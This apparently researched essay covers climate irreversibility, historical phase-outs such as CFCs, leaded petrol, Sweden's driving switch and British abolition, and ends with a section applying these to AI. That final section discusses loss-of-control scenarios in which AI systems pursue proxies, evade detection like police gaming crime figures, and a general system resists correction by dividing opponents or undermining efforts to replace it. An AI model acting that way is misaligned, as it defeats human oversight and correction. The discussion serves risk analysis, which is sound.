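Demand for electricity is also growing in rich countries where it had barely changed for years, partly because companies are building data centres to train and run AI systems. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 1.5 percent of the world's total, and would use about 945 by 2030. It expected renewables to supply nearly half of the increase, and gas and coal together to supply more than 40 percent.

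Data centres account for less than a tenth of the expected growth in global electricity demand, so they are not the main reason the world still burns fossil fuels. But they are concentrated in a few places, and the IEA expected them to cause almost half of the growth in US electricity demand up to 2030. US greenhouse gas emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because of higher electricity demand and a return to coal, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Data centres can explain only part of the rise, since cold weather and expensive gas also led utilities to burn more coal. Researchers expect US fossil emissions to fall by 1.3 percent in 2026. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has spent hundreds of millions of dollars to revive the coal industry and has repealed emission standards for coal and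 gas plants.

A new gas plant may emit CO2 for decades. Global Energy Monitor reported in January 2026 that US developers were planning or building about 250 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity, more than a third of it to power data centres directly. By Seto and colleagues' rule of thumb, 250 gigawatts would emit about 21 billion tonnes of CO2 over its lifetime, or roughly six months of the world's current emissions. Developers will probably never build some of these plants, because gas turbines are in short supply and companies often propose more projects than they need. Others may close early or run for fewer hours if batteries keep getting cheaper.

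One of the largest is in Homer City, Pennsylvania, where a coal plant closed in 2023 after more than 50 years. Its owners plan to replace it with a gas plant of about 4.4 gigawatts, more than twice the size of the old one, to supply a data centre campus. They chose the site partly because the coal plant's power lines, substations and water supply are still there.

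## Which effects of climate change cannot be undone?

The coal plant at Homer City has closed, but much of the CO2 it emitted is still in the air, and some will stay there for thousands of years. If the world stopped burning fossil fuels tomorrow, the planet would not soon cool to its earlier temperature, and the sea would keep rising. But the planet would probably stop getting much warmer, so how much lasting damage occurs still depends largely on what people burn from now on.

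### Warming for each tonne of CO2

The warming caused by CO2 depends mainly on the total amount people have ever emitted. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) describes the relationship as nearly linear. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

The line is straight because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. But as emissions add up, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of them, so more of each tonne stays in the air.

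The timing of emissions hardly affects global temperature. In *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020) ran nine climate models with the same total emissions on two schedules. In seven of them, the two schedules produced indistinguishable temperatures once emissions had stopped on both. Global temperature is therefore not path dependent in the way that railway gauge is.

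We can use the IPCC's figure to estimate how much warming existing equipment will cause. The equipment that existed in 2018 had committed emissions of 658 billion tonnes, which gives

0.658 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.30°C

or between 0.18 and 0.41°C with the IPCC's range. The 300 billion tonnes or more that this equipment still has left to emit would cause at least 0.14°C, and newer equipment will add to that.

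Human-caused warming reached 1.38°C in 2025, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. Current policies would add another 1.4°C, bringing it to 2.8°C by 2100. Even if today's equipment causes 0.3°C of that increase, that is only about a fifth. Most of the rest would come from equipment not yet built, deforestation and other gases such as methane.

### When emissions stop

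This calculation assumes that CO2 causes no further warming once people stop emitting it. The change in temperature after emissions stop is called the zero emissions commitment, and it depends on two opposing processes. The ocean now keeps the surface cooler by absorbing a great deal of heat, but as the water warms it absorbs less, and the surface warms. Meanwhile, the ocean, plants and soils keep absorbing CO2, so more heat escapes into space.

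MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 models of these processes. In each one, people emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, equal to about 3,700 billion tonnes of CO2, and then stopped. Fifty years later the temperature had changed by an average of −0.07°C, with a range from −0.36 to +0.29°C. The best estimate is therefore close to zero, but the range is wide. Over a few decades, the ocean absorbs too little carbon to offset the warming caused by its falling uptake of heat, so whether the temperature rises or falls depends on how much CO2 the land absorbs. Estimates of this amount differ between models, and many models leave out thawing permafrost or the nutrient shortages that limit plant growth.

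In the main experiment, emissions rose steeply and then stopped abruptly. *flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025) instead held emissions constant for a century, at close to today's level. The temperature change afterwards, up or down, was on average about 30 percent smaller. However, *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* cites a 1 in 6 chance that further warming will exceed 15 percent of the total, or 0.3°C in a world that had warmed by 2°C, and suggests that the true chance may be higher.

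Most of the warming that people sometimes say is already "in the pipeline" would come from future emissions. MacDougall and colleagues trace the misunderstanding to a figure in the IPCC's 2007 report for how much the world would warm if the concentration of greenhouse gases stayed constant. The concentration of CO2 falls when emissions stop, so it would stay constant only if people kept emitting.

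These experiments cover only CO2. Burning coal also releases particles that reflect sunlight, so ending all emissions at once would quickly cause some warming as the particles disappeared. A slower cooling would follow as methane and other gases broke down.

### What lasts for centuries

| Effect | After CO2 emissions stop | If people later cool the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Higher global temperature | Lasts for 1,000 years or more | Reversible by definition |
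| Higher sea level | Goes on rising for centuries to millennia | Still rises, but less |
| Loss of an ice sheet past its tipping point | Continues for centuries to millennia | May need a colder climate than before to regrow |
| Carbon lost from permafrost | Adds slightly to warming for centuries | Soils take thousands of years to rebuild their store |
| Extinction of species | Permanent | Permanent |

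Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009) projected the climate to the year 3000 in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*. While emissions are growing, about half of the CO2 that people have emitted is in the air. About a fifth of the emitted CO2 stays there for thousands of years, which is roughly 40 percent of the peak increase. If CO2 rose from its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million to 800, it would still be at about 490 after a millennium without emissions. The temperature would stay within about half a degree of its level when emissions stopped.

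Changes in rainfall would also persist. Solomon and colleagues expected 2°C of warming to reduce dry-season rain by nearly 20 percent in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia. By comparison, rainfall dropped by about 10 percent for one or two decades in the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s.

*Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* (2009) defines a change as irreversible if it would last beyond the year 3000, assuming that nobody removed CO2 from the air or cooled the planet artificially. The title of RealClimate's commentary on the paper, *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unstoppable* (2009), is a useful correction, because people can still prevent further warming even if they can't undo the warming so far.

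The sea warms more slowly than the air because heat takes centuries to mix into the deep ocean. Water expands as it warms, and Solomon and colleagues estimated that this expansion alone would eventually raise sea level by 0.2 to 0.6 metres for each degree of warming. Melting glaciers and ice sheets would add more, perhaps several metres.

Permafrost, or permanently frozen ground, contains carbon from plants that died long ago. When it thaws, microbes turn some of the carbon into CO2 and methane. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) estimate that each century above 1.5°C of warming would release enough carbon from permafrost and northern peat to raise the temperature in 2300 by 0.02°C, or perhaps 0.04°C. This loss of carbon is hard to reverse, but on this estimate it isn't a runaway process.

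Some species are already extinct, and a later fall in temperature will not bring them back. In 2019 Australia declared the Bramble Cay melomys extinct. This rodent lived on one small, low island in the Torres Strait, where seawater had repeatedly flooded the plants it ate.

### Ice that does not return the way it went

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change reinforces itself and continues even if the original cause gets no stronger. Many systems with tipping points also show hysteresis, which means that returning conditions to the point where the change began is not enough to reverse it.

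Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, and in many places the rock slopes down towards the interior. When warm seawater melts the edge, the ice retreats onto deeper ground. The ice there is thicker and flows into the sea faster, so the edge can keep retreating even if the water gets no warmer.

In *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2020), Julius Garbe and colleagues simulated how the ice sheet responds when the climate warms very slowly and then cools again. Warming of around 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures made a partial collapse of West Antarctica's ice unavoidable. The ice did not regrow to its modern extent until the world was at least 1°C colder than in pre-industrial times. Between these two temperatures, the ice sheet could be large or small, depending on whether the world had previously been warmer. This makes the ice path dependent, although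 global temperature mostly isn't.

The simulation shows where the ice would eventually settle, but not how quickly. Ice sheets take centuries or millennia to collapse, so a short period above the threshold may do less damage than a long one. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* estimates the chance that at least one of four systems will tip by 2300: the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the Atlantic's overturning circulation and the Amazon rainforest. In a scenario based on the policies of 2020, the chance is between 23 and 71 percent, with a middle estimate of 45 percent. If warming goes well above 1.5°C but returns below it by 2100, the chance is at most 10 percent, with a middle estimate of 2 percent.

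### Have coral reefs passed a tipping point?

In October 2025, 160 scientists from 23 countries announced that warm-water coral reefs had probably become the first large natural system to pass a climate tipping point. Tim Lenton, who led their *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, said they were "almost certain" of this, according to Dawn's *World’s coral reefs crossing survival limit, experts warn* (2025).

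Corals live with algae that supply most of their food. When the water is too warm, they expel the algae and turn white, and they may starve if the heat lasts. Reefs need years to recover, so frequent heatwaves can kill a reef that could survive any one of them alone.

The report puts the tipping point for reefs at 1.2°C of warming, with an upper limit of 1.5°C. The world had already passed 1.2°C when the previous report came out in 2023. Global Tipping Points, which produced both reports, says it waited to declare that reefs had reached their tipping point because it did not yet know how soon warming would approach the upper limit. Then 2024 was about 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and dangerous heat reached more than 80 percent of reefs during the longest and most severe global bleaching on record. The group thinks reefs will survive on a meaningful scale only if warming falls back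 to 1.2°C, and eventually lower.

Some reef scientists think this goes too far. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland told the Guardian that reefs were declining, but he said there was growing evidence that corals could adapt and some reefs might remain viable at 2°C of warming. Both sides accept that the damage is severe, and they disagree mainly about how quickly corals can become more tolerant of heat.

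Current human-caused warming of 1.38°C is within the report's range of uncertainty for the threshold, so "almost certain" seems too strong for reefs as a whole. Reefs are also thousands of separate ecosystems, and a single global threshold hides large differences between them. The evidence that many reefs are already lost or dying is much stronger than the evidence that nearly all of them are bound to be lost.

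### Removing CO2 from the air

Human-caused warming is increasing by about 0.27°C a decade and would pass 1.5°C in around four years at that rate. Many plans for meeting the Paris Agreement's goal now involve an overshoot, in which warming exceeds 1.5°C and later falls because people remove more CO2 than they emit.

If removing CO2 cools the planet as much as emitting it warms it, lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would take

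0.1 / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 billion tonnes

or almost six years of today's fossil emissions. Schleussner and colleagues put current removal by methods other than planting trees at about 2 million tonnes a year. At that rate the job would take 110,000 years. They report that these methods would have to grow more than a thousandfold by 2050 to play the part that climate plans give them.

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether carbon removal would work if people could do it on this scale. They simulated emitting 1,250 billion tonnes of carbon, enough to warm the world by about 2°C on the IPCC's estimate, and then removing all of it by year 300 of the simulation. The simulated world ended up between 0.7°C cooler and 0.5°C warmer than it started. The rise in global temperature is therefore largely reversible in principle, but the exact result is uncertain.

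The amount of carbon dioxide that would have to be removed is also uncertain. Schleussner and colleagues examined a plan that would limit warming to about 1.5°C if the climate responded as expected. They simulated it 2,237 times with different assumptions about the climate. In a quarter of the runs, getting back to 1.5°C by 2100 required removing more than about 400 billion tonnes, which is more than ten years of fossil emissions at the current rate. Their model is simple, and they acknowledge that scientists have little data on how the climate responds to removal.

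Some effects of exceeding 1.5°C of warming would remain even if the temperature later returned to that level. Sea level would rise by about 80 cm by 2300 without an overshoot, and each century spent above 1.5°C would add about 40 cm. In two detailed models, changes in Atlantic currents affected regional climates, mostly in the far north, long after the global temperature had come back down. Deaths from heatwaves during the overshoot could not be undone either.

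Cooling would still be worthwhile. Lowering the global temperature by 0.03 to 0.04°C a decade after it peaks, instead of holding it at the peak, would avoid about 40 cm of sea-level rise by 2300. But a town that builds flood defences in 2030 has to prepare for the peak, because later cooling might not affect its plans unless they look 50 years or more ahead.

Meeting the Paris Agreement's target of net zero for all greenhouse gases may be enough to cause some cooling. Nathaniel Tarshish and colleagues estimate that reaching this target this century, and staying there, would lower temperatures by at least 0.6°C over the following centuries, according to the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026). This is more cooling than in the CO2 experiments, where temperatures barely changed, because the warming effect of methane and other short-lived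 gases fades. The sea would continue to rise and become more acidic.

### Physical and social irreversibility

An ice sheet that has passed its tipping point keeps retreating without further human action, whereas an institution lasts only as long as people keep it going. The Native Land Court, for example, could divide Māori land only while judges held hearings, Parliament funded them and officials enforced the titles. Similarly, a coal plant stops emitting CO2 when its workers stay at home or its fuel runs out.

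Institutions are easier to end in principle than physical changes to the climate, because people can end them by acting differently. In practice they may be harder to end than this suggests, because the people who benefit from them can respond to opponents. New Zealand's settlers and government, for example, repeatedly found ways around Māori attempts to control land sales collectively. Engineers removing CO2 would face enormous costs and perhaps political opposition, but the atmosphere, unlike people, would not respond strategically to their efforts.

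Farming has some features of both. People have to plant and harvest every year, so in one sense they keep the system going, but a population too large to live by foraging will starve if it stops farming.

Clarke recognised that social forces prolong the emissions that cause climate change, while physical processes preserve their effects. Permanent damage is therefore poor evidence that a harmful institution can last for ever, but it does show that an institution can have permanent effects without lasting long. Even if governments closed every coal plant within a few decades, the sea would still be rising centuries later.

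## Which entrenched practices have been undone, and how?

People have deliberately ended some entrenched practices while they were still in wide use. The clearer examples are the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, the end of leaded petrol, Sweden's change of driving side and British abolition. Clarke left such counterexamples to lock-in for future work. The companies that sold leaded petrol paid for research that defended it, and by the 1970s almost all of the world's petrol contained lead, but no country has sold it for cars since 2021. Decolonisation is a partial example, since formal rule ended but many of its effects did not.

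### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard coolant in refrigerators and the propellant in many spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980 because the substitutes would have cost more and nobody had to buy them.

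In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, before anyone had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Governments later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest.

The United States had good reason to act whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would still have gained almost $1.4 trillion, about 65 times the cost. These benefits are spread over more than a century and depend on how one values a life, but acting would have been worthwhile even if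 they were much smaller. By contrast, a country that cuts its CO2 emissions alone usually recovers only a small part of the cost.

Other countries had less to gain, so the treaty made it expensive to stay out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members or buy refrigerators containing CFCs from them. The economist Scott Barrett argues that this turned a collective action problem into something closer to a coordination problem, because a country did better to join once most of its customers had. Rich members also set up a fund that has paid developing countries more than $4 billion towards the cost of switching. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It could expect to sell the substitutes, and a worldwide rule would stop competitors from undercutting it with the old product.

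Countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances by the time of a 2022 assessment, according to Meteorological Technology International. Some producers cheated. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Scientists can measure the gas in the air, so illegal production on this scale is hard to hide.

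Industry changed much faster than the ozone layer is recovering. The 2022 assessment, as summarised by the US agency NOAA, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, but only around 2066 over Antarctica. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In September 2026 the hole was about 5 million square kilometres larger than usual for the time of year, which *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026) links to unusually cold air over the South Pole. The weather can therefore hide the recovery for a year or two.

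Many of the replacement chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase those down too, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### A century of leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead improved engine performance (Michigan Public, 2021). People were raising concerns about it by 1924, according to NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021). That year five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey.

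Ethanol, like lead, prevented the knocking that damaged engines, but it took far more ethanol than lead, and General Motors could not patent it. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on owners to promote the better technology, but these companies owned the harmful one. For about 40 years, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on whether leaded petrol harmed the public.

The industry's position weakened in the United States partly because of new limits on smog. To meet them, carmakers fitted most of their 1975 models with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Filling stations then had to sell unleaded petrol, and carmakers who had once profited from lead now wanted it removed from petrol. Regulators also cut the amount of lead allowed in leaded petrol. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent.

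The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and the European Union did not ban it until 2000, although *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the UN's environment agency, UNEP, dates the bans in most rich countries to the 1980s or earlier. In 2002, when 117 countries still used leaded petrol, UNEP and its partners began a campaign that advised governments, tested people's blood for lead, and invested in refinery upgrades. Oil dealers and lead producers resisted. In 2010 Innospec, a manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying it. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, used up its supply in July 2021.

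UNEP credits the end of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths and saving $2.45 trillion a year. The money figure comes from a 2010 study that counted lower crime among the benefits, according to Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*. Researchers still disagree about how much lead contributed to crime, so the total is uncertain. Lead's harm to children's brains is much better established and would have justified the change even without a fall in crime.

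### Sweden changes sides

Sweden used to drive on the left, although its neighbours Norway, Finland and Denmark drove on the right. No driver could switch alone. In a 1955 referendum, 82.9 percent voted to stay on the left and 15.5 percent to switch, according to *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition till riksdagen angående övergång till högertrafik* (1963), the bill in which the government proposed the switch anyway. Parliament approved it by almost six to one, and the whole country switched at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967.

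The immediate benefits looked modest. The bill cites a committee that could link only 49 of the 32,706 road accidents police investigated in 1953 to the difference in driving side. But vehicles crossed the border about 3.7 million times in 1960, and business groups thought the number might triple within a decade or so.

The cost was also rising, as Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, shows by comparing successive estimates.

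| Year | Cost of switching, million kronor |
|---|---|
| 1943 (estimate) | 16 |
| 1946 (estimate) | 27 |
| 1959 (estimate) | 215 |
| 1967 (final cost) | 628 |

Some of this is inflation, but Sweden also had many more vehicles, signs and junctions to convert. Many county governments argued for switching soon for this reason. A society that campaigned for left-hand driving replied that new motorways, where the two directions never meet, might make a later switch easier. The economic historian Lars Magnusson agrees with the counties. In BBC Worklife's *A ‘Thrilling’ Mission to Get the Swedish to Change Overnight*, he guesses that the cost today would be at least ten times higher.

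The Swedish government paid almost the whole cost of the switch to driving on the right through a temporary tax on vehicles. More than half of the money went on buses, trams and other vehicles, because bus doors would be on the wrong side after the switch. Car owners had little to change except their headlamps, because most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left.

On the first Monday after the switch there were 157 minor accidents, slightly fewer than on a normal Monday, and nobody died. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, probably because people drove more carefully, and returned to their old level about three years later. Deaths per car kept falling, though, as Popular Science points out. The economist Felix Rösel compared Sweden with other European countries and estimated that switching earlier would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966,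 because drivers who sit next to the kerb can't see well enough to overtake safely. If he is right, many people died because voters rejected the switch in 1955. Two months after the switch, 57 percent of people favoured it and 20 percent opposed it.

When Sweden switched to driving on the right, the new rule needed little enforcement because choosing a side of the road is a coordination problem. But unlike the drivers in Liebowitz and Margolis's story, most Swedes didn't think the switch was worth the trouble until it was over.

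### The slave trade and slavery

In the 1780s British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other country, and some members of Parliament owned plantations in the West Indies. In 1787 a small group, most of them Quakers, founded a society in London to end the trade. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against it. The House of Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords stalled, and war with revolutionary France soon made reformers look dangerous. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

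Slavery itself continued in the colonies. At the end of 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica, and the authorities killed or executed more than 500 of them. In Britain, the Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the small constituencies that had given the planters seats in Parliament. Mahoney argues that an institution falls when its supporters weaken or its opponents grow stronger. That argument fits this case well, because both happened within a year.

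An 1833 act ended slavery in most of the British Empire from August 1834 and covered about 800,000 enslaved people. Parliament paid their owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending, or £25 for each enslaved person. The enslaved people got nothing, and most had to keep working unpaid for their former owners for more than 40 hours a week until 1838, under a system called apprenticeship. They could never have paid the compensation themselves, so the settlement depended on British taxpayers.

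Opponents of abolition had long argued that other countries would take over the slave trade, and they largely did. Traders shipped more than 2.5 million people to the Americas after 1807. Britain paid Spain £400,000 to restrict its trade, pressed other governments into treaties, and sent warships to patrol the African coast, where they freed about 150,000 people. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign against the trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for 60 years. Their estimate includes lost business and higher sugar prices as well as naval spending. The figure is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain acted for profit.

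### Was abolition bound to happen?

Britain's slave colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade, as Seymour Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977). The book persuaded most historians to reject Eric Williams's argument in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because industrialisation had made it less profitable.

MacAskill suggests in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* (2006) examines why a movement arose in Britain in the late 1780s and not earlier. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown gives much of the credit to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created the conditions for a few committed people to come together and choose slavery as their cause. If the timing depended on Britain losing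 a war, the movement could easily have started later or failed. According to HistPhil (2023), almost all scholarship on abolitionism today at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

*On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill attributes abolition to changes in people's moral views and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slaveowners. This is a good point about how slavery ended. Britain abolished slavery peacefully and paid slaveowners, whereas enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, and some four million people in the United States became free through a civil war. But revolutions and wars are not obviously more predictable than abolitionist campaigns, so the objection does little to show that abolition was inevitable.

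There is other evidence against an economic explanation. The Netherlands was a rich trading country with hardly any popular movement against slavery, and it kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in the twentieth century, so an industrial economy can use coerced labour.

But opposition to slavery began in several places. Some northern American states began to abolish it before the London society existed, and Denmark passed a law against its slave trade in 1792. Another country might have led the way if Britain had not. Britain pushed for some of the many abolitions that followed, including Brazil's 1850 ban on importing slaves, so they don't prove that slavery was doomed. The date of British abolition was almost certainly contingent. It is much harder to say whether slavery would have survived to the present without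 British abolition, and MacAskill's suggestion is possible but unproven.

### What the four cases share

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Swedish driving side | British slavery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available substitute | Partly; companies developed many after the treaty | Yes, but refineries needed upgrades | Yes, equally good | Paid labour, usually dearer for planters |
| Number of producers | A few large chemical companies | Very few makers of the additive | None; one government set the rule | Tens of thousands of slaveowners |
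| Visible harm | Only with instruments, until the ozone hole | Workers' deaths early; wider harm needed blood tests | Slight | Obvious to anyone who looked |
| Enforcement | Trade bans and measurements of the air | National bans and fuel standards | Hardly needed | Courts, treaties and warships |
| Treatment of the losers | Fund for developing countries; makers sold substitutes | Help with refineries | Tax paid for conversion | £20 million for owners, nothing for the enslaved |
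| Years from first warning to reversal | 13 to the treaty, 36 to the worldwide phase-out | 97 | About 40 | 145, counting from a Quaker protest in 1688 |

In all four cases, somebody paid at least part of the switching cost for people who could otherwise have blocked or delayed the change. The money went to people with power rather than those most in need, most clearly in 1833, when Britain compensated slave owners and not the people they had enslaved. Governments could also enforce each change at a limited number of places, such as chemical plants, refineries or ports, though enforcing abolition took far more effort than the other changes. And people could keep most of what the old practice had provided. Refrigerators, cars and roads stayed in use, and the colonies went on growing sugar, although Jamaica grew much less. By contrast, giving up farming would have meant giving up most of the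 food supply, and fossil fuels provide far more of what people need than CFCs did.

The other features vary. Slavery lasted for thousands of years even though its harm was visible, while governments restricted CFCs before most people could have noticed any damage. A cheap substitute helped in Sweden but was not available to planters. CFCs were easier to control because they had few producers, but leaded petrol also had few producers, and they defended it for decades. The number of years in the last row depends on what counts as a warning. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slaveholding in the fourth century, and counting that as a warning would make the delay more than 1,400 years.

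### The trouble with choosing successes

Four chosen successes are as biased a sample as Clarke's three failures. Suppose people have ended 20 of 100 harmful practices, and 16 of those 20 had a cheap substitute. If 64 of the 80 surviving practices had one too, the share is 80 percent in both groups, and knowing whether a practice had a substitute would not help us predict whether it ended. Someone who looked only at the 20 successes could wrongly conclude that substitutes were important.

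Two comparisons of similar cases with different results suggest, but can't prove, that a binding date and a small number of producers help to undo an entrenched practice. The United States could have changed its units of measurement much as Sweden switched to driving on the right, on a set date. Instead, Congress passed a law in 1975 that encouraged metric units but made the change voluntary and set no deadline. The government closed the board in charge in 1982, and most Americans still use miles and pounds. Lead has been removed from petrol, but UNEP still lists paint and batteries as sources of lead pollution. Many small firms make paint, whereas only a handful ever made the petrol additive, which may be why the additive disappeared first.

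Some of the successes are also incomplete. Small propeller planes still burn leaded fuel. After 1834, British colonies brought in more than a million Indian workers on contracts that made leaving their jobs punishable by prison. Mauritania did not abolish slavery until 1981, and the International Labour Organization estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. That is far more than Britain freed, but a much smaller share of humanity than lived in slavery around 1800, and no government now openly defends slavery.

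## How are these cases used to argue about AI?

In 2020 Clarke used the agricultural revolution, climate change and the colonisation of New Zealand to assess the danger of AI systems one day running much of the economy in pursuit of the wrong goals. Other writers have used the same or related episodes to argue about AI, and they do not all draw the same lesson.

### Clarke's argument step by step

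Clarke did not lay out his reasoning as premises, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Companies and governments let AI systems run a very large part of the economy before anyone knows how to make them pursue what people really want, so the systems pursue proxies.
2. In the past, the five mechanisms have kept people on a harmful course, or delayed them until some of the damage was permanent.
3. The same mechanisms would make it hard for people to take control back from AI systems.
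4. Some of the mechanisms would be stronger than they were in the past.
5. It is therefore plausible that people would fail to correct the course in time.

The first premise comes from Christiano's scenario, and the three cases don't support it. They support the second premise and make the third easier to believe. Clarke thought the mechanisms alone showed that a permanent loss of control was possible, and he used history to argue that it was plausible. He called this evidence "far from decisive" and said he might change his mind completely if he knew more about how quickly AI would improve and how general its abilities would be.

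On the fourth premise, Clarke expected AI to make it harder for people to agree that anything was wrong. Misinformation could do this by scattering the attention of people who might otherwise have worked on the problem together, even if it convinced no one of a falsehood. He also expected people to depend on AI more than on any earlier technology. Farms and factories still needed workers at most stages of production, whereas in Christiano's scenario the economy could run without most people. If AI systems did most of the work in medicine and law, universities would probably save money by closing the schools that train doctors and lawyers.

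Population size did more than lost skills to keep people farming, which suggests that lost skills may not be the main problem with relying on AI. A country that still had some doctors could reopen its medical schools and train new ones within a decade or so. It would be in much more trouble if its food, water and power relied on work that people could not do at the necessary scale, however well trained they were.

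Clarke thinks more general AI systems might oppose a correction more strongly. An AI police service whose only task is to keep the number of complaints low until the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no use for a long campaign to change public opinion. A more general system with longer-term goals could divide its opponents, cut the funding for research into better AI, or undermine the people leading the effort to replace it.

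### Speed and warning signs

Clarke suspects that governments would have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared faster. He thinks AI could be dangerous if change is very slow, because people may get no clear warning or may ignore it, but also if change is very fast, because the first clear warning may be the disaster itself.

Christiano once guessed that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Clarke was very uncertain but leaned towards thinking that faster change is worse on balance, because institutions move slowly even when they are determined to act. The Montreal Protocol, for example, came 13 years after the first scientific warning about CFCs. In a world changing ten times as fast, those 13 years would bring as much change as 130 years at the old pace.

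He recommended describing the likely warning signs in advance, so that people would recognise them. The ozone treaty gives this some support, because the chemists' earlier warnings had already given governments a likely explanation when the ozone hole was found.

### How bad would the outcome be?

Clarke thought it unclear how bad a future shaped by proxies would be, and described four possibilities.

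| Compared with today | What happens to people |
|---|---|
| Much worse | They become far less powerful than AI systems and slowly die out, as some insects have in our world |
| Worse | They no longer age or fall ill, but they have no real freedom or understanding of the world and live in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities |
| Better | They keep some influence, but their values are one force among many, and they can use only 1 percent of the resources in space that humanity might have had |
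| Much better | They correct the proxies along the way and lead fairly worthwhile lives, but still use only part of those resources |

He believed that Christiano had the third possibility in mind, but saw no clear reason to think it was the most likely. Two of the four are better than the present and count as failures only compared with what humanity could have achieved. Donald Hobson, who commented on the post, thought the milder outcomes could not last. In his view, almost any simple target would lead a powerful enough system to remake the world, leaving no room for people.

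Clarke suggested looking at human institutions that already pursue measurable targets. Some US police departments tracked crime with a system called CompStat, and the figures affected officers' pay and promotion. American cities at first became much safer, but officers also began leaving crimes out of the records. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down by 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Academics are under similar pressure to publish, which does some harm to research, but they still do a great deal of good work.

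People eventually noticed what the police were doing to the figures, but Clarke worried that AI systems would be harder to catch because it is hard to tell why they act as they do. Shah replied that human brains are even harder to inspect, so an office that replaced its staff with AI systems one by one would not necessarily become harder to understand. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that you can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is hard to find out why Facebook's algorithm chose a particular post. Clarke accepted that AI systems would probably replace individual people before whole institutions, but added that competition might then push those institutions into forms that nobody could understand.

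### How well New Zealand fits

Shah called New Zealand "a surprisingly good fit" and expected a loss of control to AI to happen in much the same way. He attributed most of the risk of lock-in to dependency and opposition.

Māori lost most of their land through government purchases and a land court, not by trading it for guns. Meanwhile, settlers came to outnumber them and took control of the government. This fuller history suggests different parallels with AI. Companies can copy an AI system far faster than ships could carry settlers, and those that profit from AI could gain influence over the laws that govern it.

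But this makes New Zealand a case of regulatory capture, to which Shah gave less weight. It also places the turning point later, since Māori still owned 80 percent of the North Island in 1860, decades after they began trading with Europeans. If AI followed the same course, the most dangerous time would be when those with an interest in its spread gained control of the institutions that could restrain it, rather than when people first benefited from it.

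### Conquest and competition

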